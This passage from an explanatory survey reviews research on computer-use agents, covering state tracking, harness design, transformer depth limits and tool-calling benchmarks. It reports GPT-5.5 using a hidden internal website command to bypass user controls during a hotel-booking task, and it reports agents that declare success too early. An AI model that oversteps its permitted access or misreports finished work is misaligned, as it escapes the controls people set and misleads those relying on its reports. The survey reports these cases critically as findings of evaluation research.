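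These scores probably understate how well agents follow their own work, because a working agent has a record of its actions and receives its screenshots in order. The test is closer to the situation an agent faces when someone else has changed something. A low score also doesn't rule out success on short tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 answered fewer than 40% of the ordering items correctly but had a reported score of 81.2% on the short tasks of the original OSWorld. However, Pillai and colleagues allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result, which may have raised the scores. Since no item contains more than three pictures, the test doesn't measure what happens as evidence accumulates over hundreds of steps.

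### Reading stored data instead of the screen

An agent might do better to read the underlying data directly than to rely on screenshots, which can hide much of it. Yang and colleagues built StateAct, a harness whose main agent has no access to the live screen. The agent instead uses commands and short programs to inspect and change files and application databases. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and the agent can check which with a one-line program.

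When work can only be done through the screen, such as dragging an object across a drawing, the main agent calls a subagent, which is a separate run of a model with its own context. It did so in 28 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Another subagent handles websites, mostly by reading the browser's internal description of a page.

StateAct also changes how the agent keeps its records. Subagents return short reports, so their screenshots never enter the main agent's context. When that context is nearly full, the harness summarises the oldest part and removes the images. A checklist of the plan is stored outside the context and added back at every turn, so summarising can't delete it. When the main agent declares the task finished, a fresh run of the model, given only the original instruction, inspects the saved result. It can send the work back up to three times. In one case it found that the agent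 had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events, although a complete file was in the downloads folder.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model in the standard screenshot-based harness. The partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost fell from about $72 to $7.80 per task. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the two harnesses scored almost the same, at 78.4% and 77.3%.

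Yang and colleagues give no scores by kind of difficulty for Opus 4.8 in the standard harness, because those runs were not public. Their results therefore don't show whether the gain came on the tasks that demand state tracking. The nearest available comparison is with other models. Each cell shows binary completion followed by the partial score.

| Tasks | Opus 4.7, standard harness | GPT-5.5, standard harness | Opus 4.8, StateAct |
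|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit-state inference | 18.6% / 50.4% | 14.0% / 47.3% | 30.2% / 60.1% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 11.6% / 52.5% | 14.0% / 50.6% | 27.9% / 66.7% |
| Conflict disambiguation | 15.4% / 48.0% | 20.5% / 51.4% | 30.8% / 64.5% |
| Dynamic environment | 30.0% / 45.1% | 30.0% / 46.2% | 30.0% / 53.5% |
| All 108 tasks | 13.9% / 49.1% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 26.9% / 61.6% |

StateAct's figures come from a newer model as well as a different harness, so only the way its lead varies across types of task is informative. Its partial score is 12.5 points higher than Opus 4.7's overall, 14 points higher on tasks with many items, and just under 10 points higher on tasks with unstated facts. This pattern is plausible because a program can check forty records as reliably as one, but a query returns the right fact only if the agent has already worked out where to look.

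All three agents completed three out of ten tasks in which the situation changes during the run. Direct access to the inbox doesn't help an agent notice these changes if it doesn't plan to open the inbox again.

The figures in the table are also raw scores, so they include any successes in which the agent avoided the difficulty. Direct access to data makes such shortcuts easier. In the hotel-booking task with the drifting pop-up, GPT-5.5 searched the website's code, found an internal command hidden from users, and used it to open the checkout page. It received full marks, but Yuan and colleagues class this as unsafe because the agent bypassed controls on what users can do. An employer might object to an agent that edits the expense portal's database, even if the resulting claim is correct.

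### Whether to blame the screen, the harness or the model

With the same model, the new harness completed 29 tasks instead of about 22, but left 79 unfinished or imperfect. This suggests that changing the harness fixes a small part of the problem, although a better design might do more.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of StateAct in separate tests to find out which ones mattered. Completion fell to 18.5% when they gave the main agent the live screen and removed its screen-handling subagent. Without compaction and the checklist, completion fell to 21.3% and the partial score dropped by 2.9 points. That smaller drop could easily be chance. Two other versions, which let subagents call further subagents, had partial scores about four points below the standard version, but agents used this option in only seven tasks. Those tasks would have had to lose around 60 points each to account for the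 difference, so ordinary variation between runs is more likely.

Agents can have access to stored data and still fail most long tasks. When Yang and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 only a command line, it completed 15.7% of the tasks, fewer than it completed with screenshots. GPT-5.5, which already worked mainly through code and files in 77 of the 108 tasks, completed only 13.0%.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the 79 tasks that StateAct didn't complete perfectly by main cause. In 38, the agent reasoned incorrectly and reached a wrong value, or misread the instruction. In 14, the result had a fault that the final check should have caught, such as a file in the wrong place. Another 22 involved sound, video or quick reactions that the model couldn't handle, or instructions with several valid readings. They left the other five unclassified.

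The final check gives the clearest evidence that the model itself was at fault. This check was a fresh run with access to the same files as the main agent but none of its notes, and it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Because of that setup, neither a blurry screenshot nor a lost memory of earlier steps can explain most of these mistakes. In many cases, the fresh run read the same source and misinterpreted it in the same way. However, the 38 tasks labeled "reasoning" don't measure how often the model lost track of state, because the label covers errors as different as failing to apply a refund, making a bad plan and misunderstanding an accounting term.

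Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are now limited by how they think and no longer by what they see. This is hard to accept in full, because in another of their experiments skill with the screen still mattered a great deal on long tasks, even though the main agent called the subagent that handles the screen in only 1.1% of its steps. They replaced that subagent with a smaller, weaker model and kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent. Scores hardly changed on four other benchmarks, but the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. If the change had affected only the 28 tasks that used the subagent in the original run, each would have had to lose about 71 points on average. The main agent may have called the weaker subagent more often, or acted on its mistaken reports.

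Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, has since scored 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run. If that result is comparable despite the uncertainty about the benchmark's release, the stronger model brought a larger gain than StateAct did.

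## Whether the design of language models limits state tracking

Several researchers argue that part of language models' weakness at state tracking comes from the transformer, the design behind most of these models, and that better training can't remove it. They have proved some of this argument mathematically.

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal representation of every token at the same time, based on that token and the ones before it. The model then predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The number of layers is fixed, so Llama-3.3-70B uses 80 whether its input is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

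Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, then 5 and 1. The ball moves to position 3 and then to 5, stays there during the next swap, and returns to 1. A person follows it one swap at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. If a transformer with 80 layers must name the ball's final position without writing anything first, it has only those 80 layers, run one after another, to work out the answer.

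### The fixed-depth argument

The argument has four premises:

1. To produce one token, a transformer makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers.
2. Every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems at any input length, as long as the circuits may grow wider.
3. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer.
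4. TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.

It follows that no transformer can track the five cups in one pass for swap lists of every length.

The premise about layers just describes the design. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the premise about TC⁰ in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), assuming that the precision of the model's arithmetic grows only slowly with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. David Barrington proved the premise about five objects in the 1980s.

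The last premise is a conjecture that most specialists believe. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to how transformers process all tokens in parallel, which also makes them practical to train at a massive scale. They expect other equally parallel designs to have similar limits.

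### Why rearranging five objects is the standard hard case

Merrill and colleagues give a light switch as an easy example of state tracking. To know whether the light is on after many presses, a model only has to count them and check whether the total is odd. It can count them all at once because their order doesn't matter. Order does matter when tracking a ball under cups that are being swapped. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping cups 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 takes it to position 5, but the same swaps in reverse order take it to position 3.

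A fixed-depth circuit can track three or four objects by splitting the work into a few stages that each resemble counting, so order alone doesn't make the problem hard. This method fails with five objects. Barrington also showed how to translate any problem in NC¹ into one about rearranging five objects, so a fixed-depth model that could solve the five-object problem could solve every problem in NC¹. Merrill and colleagues use the same kind of translation to show that following chess moves is equally hard if each move lists only its starting and target squares.

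Most updates in office work are simpler than this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels, each including the ones before it. The table gives an example of each level from the expense claim.

| Level | What an update can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | set a value that never changes | the employee number |
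| Overwriting | replace a value with a new one | a corrected account code |
| Self-referential | work out a new value from the old one, such as by adding a fixed amount | deducting the $461.50 refund |
| By reference | copy or exchange values between variables | swapping the amounts on two lines |

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, only the by-reference level contains problems outside TC⁰. An idealised transformer, whose precision grows slowly with input length, can handle the other three levels in one pass. Under stricter precision assumptions, a transformer can handle only the write-once level and some overwriting. The theoretical limit therefore depends a good deal on the precision assumed.

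### How slowly the required depth grows

Tracking the cups takes more layers as the list of swaps gets longer, but not one layer per swap. A model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round doubles the number of swaps that a single rearrangement covers, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps.

Li, Guo and Andreas found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) that transformers can learn to track state. They trained or fine-tuned models to give the order of a set of objects after a sequence of rearrangements. To find out how the models did it, they altered the first rearrangement in an input, restored parts of the original internal activity at different layers, and checked which restorations brought back the original answer.

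The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring groups as described above. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a less robust form of grouping to choose among the remaining ones. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model simulated the rearrangements one at a time. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and sometimes greatly affected its performance on long sequences.

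This weakens the fixed-depth argument in practice. If each round took one layer, 16 layers would be enough for 64,000 swaps, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. The proof rules out only a single model that works at every length, so a model could still work at every length an agent will meet. This doesn't establish whether training produces such a model.

### What written reasoning adds

The main reply to the fixed-depth argument is that a model can use many passes to reach an answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the latest position, and a list of 1,000 swaps gets at least 1,000 passes. Researchers call this written reasoning "chain of thought."

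Three groups, including Merrill and Sabharwal, have proved theorems about chain of thought. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises them as showing that chain of thought extends what transformers can compute from TC⁰ to problems solvable in polynomial time. These include the cups problem at any length.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model trained on ordinary text will write down the right facts at the right moment. They also assume that the model can write as many steps as the problem needs and carries out each one correctly. A real model can write only a limited number of steps and sometimes copies a position wrongly.

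### The deterministic horizon

Guo and colleagues measured how quickly such slips ruin an answer. In their main test, PermutationProbe, a model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 elements into another by swapping neighbours, writing out the new order after each swap. A puzzle's depth, which ranges from 1 to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also used seven other kinds of task, such as tracing Python programs and solving selected problems from existing software, web and database benchmarks.

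GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. It ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. They model the chance of an error at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L is how much it rises with each step. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most about

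exp(−ε₀d − γd²/2L)

For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/L at 0.001, so the error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Under the formula, reliability falls to 95% after about 2.4 steps and to 50% after about 22.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured accuracy declines more gradually past the threshold than the collapse described in the paper's lay summary on the conference's website. GPT-4o averaged 64.5% at depths of 11 to 20, 43.0% at 21 to 30 and 25.8% at 31 to 40. The threshold is also a poor guide to which model is better at long puzzles. Llama-3.3-70B has a threshold of 28 steps and GPT-4o has one of 22, but GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the puzzles deeper than 20, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 24.6%.

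Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to the architecture, arguing that as the written reasoning grows, the model's attention spreads over more tokens and it loses track of the current order. In five open models, accuracy fell as attention spread out, but both also change with depth, so the correlation doesn't show that the spread caused the errors. By their own estimate, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their formula requires, and they didn't measure the rest.

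They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions. Its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose by only 0.9 points, which they interpret as evidence of an architectural limit. One small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence for a limit on all transformers, as they partly concede. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also has a horizon of 28 steps, compared with 20 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so any limit rises with model size.

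Some failures weren't about state tracking either, because the model has to find a route as well as follow it. In a sample of 2,847 failed attempts across all the tasks, 21% ended because the model declared success too early, and in 11% it got stuck in a loop.

### Newer models and longer runs

The models in that study are now old, and the reasoning models ran at medium or default effort. Guo and colleagues treat these models' horizons as lower bounds. They also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, although few of the failed attempts they sampled hit the cap.

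*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests newer models. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a list of variable assignments and must report the final values. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well at the write-once and overwriting levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

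Judging by the benchmark's typical prompt lengths, 10,000 tokens hold roughly 400 to 700 assignments. Each swap in StateBench takes three assignments, so the limit is about 230 swaps. This suggests that newer models get further than 31 steps, but the comparison is loose because StateBench doesn't require the model to search for a solution, and accuracy would have dropped below 50% before it reached chance.

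The fixed-depth argument doesn't easily explain the failures on self-referential updates, since an idealised transformer can handle these updates in a single pass. By-reference updates should also be possible with enough written reasoning. The models may have made slips or stopped reasoning too soon. The paper doesn't state how much reasoning they could do or whether they could run code, so its results don't show which happened.

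Agents also run for far more than 31 steps without collapsing, as in the 493-step expense run. After most actions, the agent gets a fresh view of the computer, so it can read the current amount from the form instead of working it out from everything it has typed. In the permutation puzzle, by contrast, the model's own writing is the only record of the current order. The horizon therefore matters for long stretches of exact reasoning between observations, and much less for the length of the whole run.

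### Recurrent and hybrid designs

A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and carries an internal state forward, so the number of sequential steps grows with the input. Merrill and colleagues found that a single-layer recurrent network could learn to combine permutations, but transformers with a fixed number of layers and two state-space models, S4 and Mamba, could not. State-space models look recurrent, but their updates are simple enough to compute in parallel, and Merrill and colleagues proved that they too are confined to TC⁰. Letting the input control how the old state carries over was enough to remove this limit.

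Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, does this. It keeps its state in a matrix S and updates it at each token:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k selects a place in the memory, v is the new content, α controls how much of the old state survives, and β is the strength of the write. With β = 1, the update erases what is stored at k and replaces it with v. With β = 2, it can swap two items. If k = (1, −1)/√2, then I − 2kkᵀ is

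| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

and multiplying by this matrix exchanges the first two rows of the memory. (For a pure swap, α is 1 and v is zero.) In theory, a Gated DeltaNet that allows β up to 2 can handle all four levels of state tracking at any length.

StateBench trained small models of each design on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet models made no errors at the three easier levels, even on the longest lists. At the by-reference level, the Gated DeltaNet models that allowed β up to 2 handled lists about ten times longer than those in training. Transformers didn't fully learn this level even at the training lengths. Hybrids, which mix the two kinds of layer, performed much like Gated DeltaNet.

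*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when the permutations are written as code that sometimes prints the current state. Linear recurrent networks, the family that includes Gated DeltaNet, did well and transformers failed. But in a variant where the actions were uncertain, linear recurrent networks could do worse than older, non-linear ones.

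These results come from models trained specifically on the task. StateBench also tested Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid version of it, both trained on general text. Neither scored better than chance on by-reference lists at any length. The hybrid's design allows it to track such updates, but its training evidently hadn't taught it to.

Wording also affected scores. Small models scored almost perfectly on write-once lists phrased like a common test of long-text recall, but close to chance when the same lists described spreadsheet cells. A limit on what the architecture can compute would not depend on wording.

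### Handing the bookkeeping to code

A few-line program can store the order of the cups in a list and apply any number of swaps without a mistake. An agent with a command line can write and run this program, so it doesn't need to track the swaps itself.

The models that Guo and colleagues tested solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles deeper than 20 when they had access to an exact solver, and 17% to 42% when they didn't. With the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest. The remaining errors came from formatting the request or copying the answer. But the solver took the starting and target orders and returned the whole solution, so the model delegated the entire puzzle rather than just the state tracking. Guo and colleagues accept that the gain is an upper bound.

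Office work rarely provides such neat input. A program can easily subtract the refund from the lodging total, but the agent first has to open the email, recognise that it concerns this stay, and tell the program to subtract $461.50. Each of these judgements depends on a short piece of text and needs few sequential steps, so a limit on depth hardly affects whether the agent gets them right.

### Agents that have files and programs

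The fixed-depth proof applies to one pass through the model. An agent makes hundreds of passes in a long task, can save notes in files, and can run programs, so the proof doesn't show that it can't keep an exact record of an expense claim.

The limit could still matter when an agent takes a value straight from a long record without reasoning first. For example, two hundred steps into the claim, it might have to fill in an amount that several messages have changed. But most such changes replace or add to the old value, and the proof doesn't cover those. Saving the current amount in a file would also avoid the problem.

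The failures on long office tasks don't look much like this limit either. In Yang and colleagues' final check, a fresh run of the model often misread a source the same way the first run had. Limited depth may partly explain why a model needs notes or code to keep exact records over hundreds of updates, but it doesn't explain why an agent with notes and code misreads a receipt or never goes back to the inbox.

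## Using tools precisely

An agent that knows the correct lodging amount still has to enter it in the claim. Precise tool use means choosing the right tool, giving it exactly the right values, making calls in the right order and reading each result correctly, which includes noticing if the portal rejects a line.

Pointing precision is the ability to click the right spot. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) measures it by checking whether the agent's click lands inside a box drawn around the target in a screenshot, so a click slightly off centre counts as much as a perfect one. Symbolic precision is the ability to supply the right date, identifier, unit or format, and a near miss in one of these is usually useless. If the account code for subsistence is 10148, entering 10149 is as wrong as entering 20000.

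Albayaydh and colleagues cite a list of seven common errors in tool calls: too few calls, repeated calls, wrong values, wrong input names, wrong input types, functions that don't exist, and invalid formatting. Software catches some of these. For example, a call to a nonexistent function returns an error, and the agent can try again. But software usually doesn't catch a wrong value of the right type.

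### A valid call with one wrong value

Suppose the conference registration cost €600, and the receipt is dated 05/06/2026, meaning 6 May. The agent has a tool that takes a date in year-month-day order and returns that day's exchange rate. The agent reads the receipt's date as 5 June and asks for the rate on 2026-06-05. The tool returns 1.14 dollars to the euro, but the rate on 6 May was 1.11, so the agent enters $684 instead of $666.

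No error appears, because 5 June is a valid date and 1.14 is the correct rate for it. The agent then searches the bank's page for a $684 charge and doesn't find one. It might conclude that the employee paid with another card, write this in its notes, and submit the line without proof of payment. Each later step is reasonable if the rate is right.

A program that checks the format of tool calls would have rejected "05/06/2026" but not a wrong date in the correct format. The bank's page shows a charge of $666, so the evidence of the mistake is on the computer. That evidence helps only if the agent takes the mismatch as a reason to doubt its own figure.

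### Clicks, drags and keystrokes

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) assesses every step of a run, not just the finished work. It has 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and the agent generally has to finish one subgoal before it can start the next. People spent more than 5,000 hours reviewing recorded runs and produced 67,264 labels. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applies the same labels to new runs.

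Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks and Opus 5 in 75.7%, a difference of about six tasks. MiniMax M3, whose weights are public, did so in 28.9%, although it scores 75.2% on the original OSWorld. The table gives the share of steps that made progress for each type of action.

| Agent | All steps | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
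| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.5% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.7% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

These figures reflect more than pointing, because a click can hit its target and still achieve nothing. MiniMax M3 seems to have a pointing problem. Its keyboard steps made progress twice as often as its clicks, and in its recorded runs it tries to close a window and misses the button. Kimi K3 is weak with the keyboard as well as the mouse, so its problem is probably broader.

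Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because the judge is less reliable about progress than about completion. It matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had finished a subgoal, almost as often as a second person did. Its agreement score on whether a step made progress was 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for a second person.

Dragging is harder than clicking for every agent in the table, but Opus 4.8 is much better at it than Opus 4.7. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically on pointer control. If so, a developer can reduce this kind of weakness within one model generation.

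Strong agents also waste steps, which a final score may not reflect. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. On average, it took 7.2 steps per completed subgoal, compared with 4.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.2 for MiniMax M3. Some subgoals are impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent 9.5 steps per impossible subgoal it attempted, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Better pointing wouldn't help here, because the agent has chosen the wrong action.

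Some agents also do worse on an unfamiliar desktop. In 79 of the tasks, the computer runs a less common version of Linux or an unusual graphical interface. Sonnet 5 completed 60.8% of these, compared with 82.1% of the tasks that use rare applications. For MiniMax M3, the rates were 10.1% and 40.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unusual desktops than with the rare applications, so the drop isn't inevitable.

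### Calling functions

Function-calling tests don't use a screen. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and it has to write the correct calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test. In one example, the model must find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and the area of a square of side 5. A model passes an item only if it makes every required call with the right values.

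When models wrote their tool calls in JSON, the usual structured format, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 84.8% of the items and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 72.2%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 81.9%. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that models had barely improved in almost two years.

Much of the remaining error more likely comes from the answer format the test expects. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on calls from the same leaderboard, counting only exact matches as correct. The model got 5.7% right with no examples and 61.6% after seeing three. Three other frontier models gained between 9 and 13 points. So few examples show a model which notation to use but can't teach it much about functions. In real work, a call in the wrong notation would often return an error that the agent could correct.

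Small differences between scores on this leaderboard are also unreliable. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) compared repeated runs of small open models under conditions that turned out to change nothing. Between 22 and 147 of 800 conversations switched between pass and fail. Some switches cancel out, so total scores move less, but a lead of two or three points may be due to chance.

Some of the errors are real, not artefacts of scoring. Most of the models in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) regularly supplied wrong values or values of the wrong type. Albayaydh and colleagues also report that models choose single functions fairly well but do much worse when they must track state over several turns or decide whether to call a function at all.

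Patel and colleagues also had the models write a short program containing all the calls, instead of making them as JSON requests. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 82.8%. GPT-4o fell to 55.0% because it wrote line breaks incorrectly, which made its programs crash. On chains of 12 or more calls, programs scored 18.8 points higher than JSON requests.

That last result is weak evidence about long office tasks. The test's functions only returned the values they received, so a model writing a program had to calculate each intermediate result itself. It could calculate the area of a square, but it would have to read an exchange rate from the tool's answer.

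The number of calls alone is rarely a problem. When a request needed 7 to 48 independent calls, all five Claude models made every one. Sonnet 5 began to leave some out at around 70 calls when it used JSON, but it made all 100 when it wrote a program. These extra tests have 31 to 52 items, apart from a few added to find Sonnet 5's limit, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

### Finding the right tool among many

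An agent may have to pick a tool before it can use one precisely. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read through 900 runs in which three models had 29 tools for jobs such as editing files and running code. One task asked for particular lines from a long text file. This is easy if the model gives the line numbers to the file-reading tool, but almost impossible if it tries to count the lines itself.

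Roig tested three models and found four recurring failures. The models acted before checking, for example by guessing how a database was organised. They replaced missing items with plausible substitutes. Irrelevant data distracted them, and under heavier work they wrote malformed calls or got stuck in loops. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable. It scored higher than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, and Roig attributes the improvement to additional reinforcement learning. All three models ran without extended reasoning and are now old, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does today.

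Many agents now have far more than 29 tools. Companies connect them to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each connected program, called a server, offers its own set of tools. Describing every tool could take up much of the context window, so some agents search for tools as they need them.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of search with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. For example, one tool might take a product name and a store name, then return whether the product is in stock there. The agent describes the information it has or wants, receives up to 30 matching tools, calls one and uses the result to search again. Every task needs at least five different calls.

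| Model | Correct answers | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 3.9% |

Half of GPT-5.4 Mini's tool calls were invalid, and an agent can't make much progress at that rate. But valid calls aren't enough, since Qwen3-14B made few invalid ones and still answered almost nothing correctly.

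The stronger models mostly failed by choosing the wrong tool. Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it produced a new value that at least one valid route to the answer needed. In 78.0% of the cases where an agent in a failed run made a call that brought no progress, it had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, while the useful tool had often appeared several searches earlier. Forgetting doesn't fully explain this, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool turned up again after the agent had gone off course, and the agent often ignored it.

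Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the useful tools with faulty ones. Some returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and some returned a wrong answer without warning, such as a refund status of "tuna". The silent failures did the most harm to all four models in this comparison. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one working route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

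The benchmark rejects any call that contains a value from a faulty tool. These rejections made up 12.0% of attempted calls when failures were silent and 9.7% when the tools returned error messages. An ordinary expense portal has no such check. Wrong values would also be harder to spot there, because an incorrect exchange rate of 1.14 looks far more believable than a refund status of "tuna".

*PlanBench-XL* covers only retail, its tools and tasks were generated with help from language models, and the models tested are a generation or more behind the current leaders. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well today's best agents choose tools at work. The MCP-Atlas benchmark is closer to ordinary office requests. According to *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), requests in MCP-Atlas don't name the tools, typically need three to six calls, and often involve several servers.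 The benchmark gives partial credit for the claims in the final answer, so an agent can score points even if some of its calls were wrong.

### Working through the screen or through code

An agent can avoid many pointing errors by working through code, but it then relies more on getting symbols exactly right. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, application interfaces or files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the graphical interface.

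GPT-5.5 misread the screen or had trouble using what it saw in 20% of its runs, compared with 46% for Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5 had fewer chances to make such errors, because it made meaningful use of the visible interface in only 27% of its runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.7, so it isn't necessarily better at pointing.

An agent that works through code can produce a file that looks right but lacks the structure the task requires. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to make one object on a slide change into another, as shown in a video tutorial. It identified the effect but inserted finished pictures instead of editable objects. In another, it exported a 3D model of a machine part that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Opus 4.7, which worked more through the applications themselves, also failed both tasks.

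Neither style has a clear advantage, since GPT-5.5 completed nearly as many tasks as Opus 4.7 did with one tool call per step. Yuan and colleagues suggest that switching between styles without settling on one causes failures, since MiniMax M3 did this most and scored zero on 45% of its runs. But a weak agent will also change its approach often when nothing it tries works, and they acknowledge that their data can't separate an agent's strategy from its ability.

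Agents also differ in how often they check the screen. The table compares runs in which Claude models could make one tool call per step with runs in which they could make several at once.

| Model and calls per step | Completed | Partial score | Calls per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Opus 4.8, several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 |
| Opus 4.7, one | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
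| Opus 4.7, several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 |

With batching, the agents made four or five calls per step on average, often without looking at the screen again between calls. Their scores barely fell, and they completed slightly more tasks, about two more for Opus 4.8 and five more for Opus 4.7. These gains could be due to chance or to the 500-step limit. Batching halved the number of steps Opus 4.7 used, and step or time limits had constrained it in 24% of its one-call runs.

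Either way, the result is indirect evidence that routine actions are now fairly accurate. If one call in five went wrong, a batch of four would contain an error more often than not, and batching should have hurt these agents' performance far more than it did.

### Whether tool use is still a main weakness

Yuan and colleagues' labels show that agents had trouble reading or using the screen in 20% of GPT-5.5's runs, 46% of Opus 4.7's, 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. These labels only partly support their claim that agents no longer struggle with basic control of the interface, and fail because they lose constraints, miss new information and skip checks. A label means that the problem was present in a run, not that it caused the failure, but shares this large are hard to reconcile with the claim that basic control is no longer an obstacle.

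Another of their labels marks final results that are plausible but inexact, with a wrong value, item or format, or with something left unsaved. It applied to 84% to 95% of runs, and to nearly every unsuccessful run. GPT-5.5, for example, fell short on 94 tasks and received the label on 92. The label describes the result and not the cause. A run that missed a refund email would get it too, so it doesn't show that symbolic precision is the real problem.

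Newer models have improved at some of this. The best commercial agents can reliably click a visible, stationary target, and they can write a valid call to a function whose description they have just read. Many open-weight models still can't click such targets reliably. For most agents, dragging is still less reliable than clicking, and moving targets and exact geometry caused failures even in the stronger models Yuan and colleagues tested.

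The remaining symbolic errors are mostly in choosing which value or tool to use, and less often in writing the call. In the exchange-rate example, the agent wrote a valid call with the wrong date and then trusted the answer. Agents are still weak at choosing a useful tool from a large collection, carrying over the right value from earlier work, and recognising a wrong result when there is no error message. "Tool use" is therefore still a main weakness only if the term includes these judgements.

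## How errors add up over many steps and repeated runs

The expense run took 493 steps. Even an agent that picks the right date, field or tool in 99 of every 100 steps would make about five mistakes in a run that long. How often such a run can still succeed depends on how those errors combine.

### The compounding formula

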